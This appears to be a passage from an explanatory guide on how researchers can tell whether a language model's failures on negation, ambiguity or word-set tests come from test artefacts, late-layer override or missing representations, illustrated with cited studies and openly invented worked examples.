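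Prompting may work better than comparing probabilities for the largest models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*) tested 21 open models on grammar. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and the larger ones did better when prompted. The two methods also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both methods were right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of items by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. A model's answers to prompts and its probabilities are therefore poor guides to each other.

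Cho (2026) found in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that prompting usually did better than comparing sentence probabilities on implied meanings, such as taking "The movie is good" to suggest that it is not excellent. But the design may have favoured prompting. The probability method compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent", and the extra word alone would tend to make the first less probable, as in any test that compares a sentence with its negation. In one prompted version, the intended answer was always option 1, so a model that tended to answer "1" would have scored well. Hu and Levy avoided this second problem by presenting the options in both orders.

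Probabilities also work less well for negation than for grammar. Grammatical sentences are usually more likely than ungrammatical ones, but true denials are often unlikely. Ettinger's test already used probabilities, and BERT still preferred "bird" after "A robin is not a". Probabilities also can't separate two readings when both have the same next word. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether "he" refers to John or Bill.

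No format is best for every model and task, so a diagnosis needs at least two formats. Llama 3.1 8B's results in Kim and colleagues' tests showed that offering a choice of answers does not always make a test easier. If a model succeeds in even one fair format, it does not completely lack the representation being tested.

The next step is to state the facts in the text, as in the sentences about Jessica and sailing, and again include a control word such as "very". Invented words such as "dax" work well because the model has learned no facts about them.

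### When a probe succeeds and prompting fails

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found a large difference between what models said and what trained probes could detect. They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous. For example, in "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person could have the telescope. They made 1,529 sentences by changing 40 originals, such as by replacing "telescope" with "binoculars", which keeps the ambiguity, or with "book", which removes it.

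Accuracy ranged from 25% to 78%, depending on the model and the type of ambiguity. Gemma nearly always answered yes. Its accuracy across all the sentences works out at 45%, close to the 44% it would have scored by always saying yes. Linear probes, however, were right at least 90% of the time at the last noun and the final punctuation mark from layer 5 onwards, and 85% to 90% of the time at the end of the prompt from layer 12. The researchers conclude that the models seem to encode ambiguity but fail to use that information in their answers.

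The comparison is unfair to the prompted models, though the result looks like override. All 1,097 sentences in the largest group have two grammatical readings. The answer key labels 541 of them unambiguous because one reading is absurd, such as using a dress to see with, but "ambiguous" would also be a reasonable answer. The probes learned the researchers' definition of ambiguity from labelled examples, but the prompted models were not given it.

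The probes may also have detected something simpler than ambiguity. The researchers trained and tested them on 142 variants of the telescope sentence, and recognising words for things people see with would often be enough to label these correctly. The probes scored 60% to 70% even at the first noun and verb, before the models had read how the sentence ends. That part of their accuracy must come from clues in the opening words or from unequal numbers of the two labels.

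A better test would train the probe on some original sentences and test it on variants of others, with an untrained baseline. When Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues trained probes to recognise categories, they similarly tested them on new nouns in one version and on new nouns from new categories in the other. For negation, the test set should include new templates and both affirmative and negative sentences. *XCOMPS* (2025) uses the same minimal pairs for prompts, sentence probabilities and trained probes, so the items cannot explain any difference between the three results.

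Even after a convincing probe result, an intervention is needed to show that the model uses the information, and the result can depend heavily on the method. Zhou and colleagues got 67.8% accuracy on negated prompts when they disabled only late attention in Llama 3.1, but at most 53.6% when they skipped all the later layers, whichever layer they started from. Skipping whole layers also removes their MLPs, some of which may help to produce the right answer. One failed intervention is therefore weak evidence against the idea that late layers override a correct answer.

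Researchers should count how many answers are right as well as how many change when "not" is added. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with direct preference optimisation, a common method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. On new questions from the dataset it had trained on, the model always changed its answer when "not" was added, but only 43% of the new answers were of the right type.

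### An invented negation test

In this invented example, researchers ask an open model whether statements such as "A snake is not a reptile" are true. They use 200 pairs of statements, each pair about a different fact, with an affirmative version and a version with "not" added. They selected these pairs because the model judges the affirmative version correctly. It judges the negated version correctly in 100 of them.

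People judge 97% of the negated statements correctly, so the items are clear. The model does about equally well on true and false negated statements, so it is not answering "yes" every time. A model that ignored "not" would get all 200 wrong, because it would repeat the answers it correctly gave to the affirmative statements. This model moves in the right direction in 188 pairs.

A score of 50% could still mean that "not" erases the model's preference, so that it answers at random. To check, the researchers sort the pairs by how strongly the model preferred its affirmative answer.

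| Preference for the affirmative answer | Negated statements right | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest 50 pairs | 38 of 50 | 62% to 87% |
| Middle 100 pairs | 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| Strongest 50 pairs | 12 of 50 | 13% to 38% |

Negation usually reverses the model's original preference when that preference is weak and fails to when it is strong. A model that guessed would get about half the items right in every row.

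Asking the model to choose the true statement from two, in both orders, hardly changes the score (104 of 200), but replacing real facts with invented ones raises it to 170 of 200. For example, the model reads "In this game, every dax is a fep" and judges "A dax is not a fep". It can therefore apply "not", at least when nothing it learned in training interferes.

The researchers next train a linear probe on affirmative and negated statements to detect whether a statement is true. On new categories and templates, it scores 90% for the affirmative ones and 87% for the negated ones, compared with 51% for a probe of an untrained copy of the model. A probe that could only detect "not" and the association separately would score at most 75%. More importantly, the probe is right on 84 of the 100 statements that the model got wrong.

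Finally, the researchers use half of the pairs to find late components that push towards the affirmative answer, and disable them on the other half. The number of right answers rises from 50 to 79 out of 100, a gain of 29 points, give or take about 10, with 33 errors corrected and 4 new ones. With these components disabled, the model still judges 98 of the 100 affirmative statements correctly. Disabling the same number of random components gives 49 right answers. Override is a good explanation for about two-thirds of the original errors. The other 17 could come from components the researchers missed or from a meaning the model never computed.

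### An invented word-set test

In another invented example, a test contains 80 sets of four words, such as piano, guitar, violin and trumpet. The keyed answer for this set is trumpet, because the others have strings. A model gives the keyed answer for 50 sets, or 62.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

When 25 people try each set, they mostly agree with the key on 46 sets but are divided on the other 34. Many choose piano, for example, because it is the only instrument that is hard to carry.

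| | Sets | Model matches the key | Model matches the key or people's other popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| People are divided | 34 | 10 | 31 |
| All | 80 | 50 | 71 |

Accepting two answers in 34 sets makes the test easier, but random guessing would still score only 36%, and the model now scores 89%. On the sets where people were divided, the model's answer differed from the answer key 24 times, and in 21 of those cases it gave the other answer that people chose. Choosing at random among the three remaining words would have produced that answer about 8 times.

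The researchers next name the property in the 34 divided sets, as in "Three of these have strings. Which does not?" The model then gives the answer in the key for 32 of them. When they name the other property, it gives the other answer for 31. The model evidently represents both properties, but the original question did not specify which one to use. Shuffling the words changes its answer in only 6 of the 80 sets, so word order is not the main problem.

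The diagnosis is a faulty test, so the researchers have no reason to train a probe. Nine of the model's answers still match neither the answer key nor the alternative that people chose, but that is too few to identify a cause.

### From results to a verdict

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| People are divided, and the model gives one of their popular answers | Test artefact |
| The model passes when the format changes but the facts and the negation stay the same | Test artefact |
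| The model fails the affirmative version too | Undecided: it may not know the fact |
| Sensitivity is high and accuracy is near 50%, with no other evidence | Undecided: "not" may only erase the preference |
| The model passes with invented facts and fails with familiar ones | Probably override, if a probe finds the right meaning in the failed items |
| A controlled probe works on the failed items, and an intervention corrects new ones | Override |
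| A controlled probe works, but interventions do nothing | Undecided: the model may not use the information, or the researchers changed the wrong components |
| A probe works only on its training templates or in one polarity | Undecided: it may rely on a surface cue |
| A probe fails, but the model passes in another format | No complete gap: the probe may have missed the information |
| The model fails in every format, and the probe has not worked on any model | Undecided: the probe may be too weak |
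| The model fails in every format, and probes that work on a similar model find nothing | Probably a representation gap |

A pattern can differ between kinds of items, so researchers should apply the table to each kind separately if there are enough items of that kind.

### Why a representation gap is hardest to establish

If a test artefact or override caused the failure, the model should succeed under the right conditions. A missing representation mostly predicts failures, and any failure, including a probe's failure to find the representation, could have another cause.

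The clearest evidence of a missing representation is two inputs that need different answers but get the same vector, because no later computation can tell them apart. Word2vec, for example, gives "screwdriver" the same vector whether it means the tool or the cocktail. Evidence this simple is rare in transformers, because changing one word affects the activations at many positions.

For a transformer, the probe needs a positive control. The same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, should find the property in a similar model that passes the test. Researchers should try several layers and positions, and both linear and MLP probes. If the probe scores 50%, they need about 385 independent test items for a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points.

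Researchers can test whether a failure arises before a model's later layers by copying activations from one prompt into another. Suppose a model fails on "a substance that is not a gas". Researchers could copy in activations from "a substance that is a solid or a liquid", which needs no negation. If the model then answers correctly, its later layers can use the meaning once they have it, so the fault lies earlier. The model might still have represented the original meaning too weakly, so this result supports a missing representation only if well-controlled probes also fail to find that meaning.

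Researchers could also use extra training to find the cause. They could train one copy of the model to handle "not" correctly and another to treat an invented word, such as "blick", as if it meant "not". If the model needs as many examples to learn "not" as to learn "blick", it probably had little useful knowledge of negation before the extra training. If it needs only a few examples of "not", and the improvement carries over to new topics and templates, it probably already had most of the knowledge it needed.

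Even then, the conclusion should apply only to the kind of negation tested. A model might not represent what "not an amphibian" excludes and still handle "not alive" correctly, because it has learned that "not alive" means "dead".
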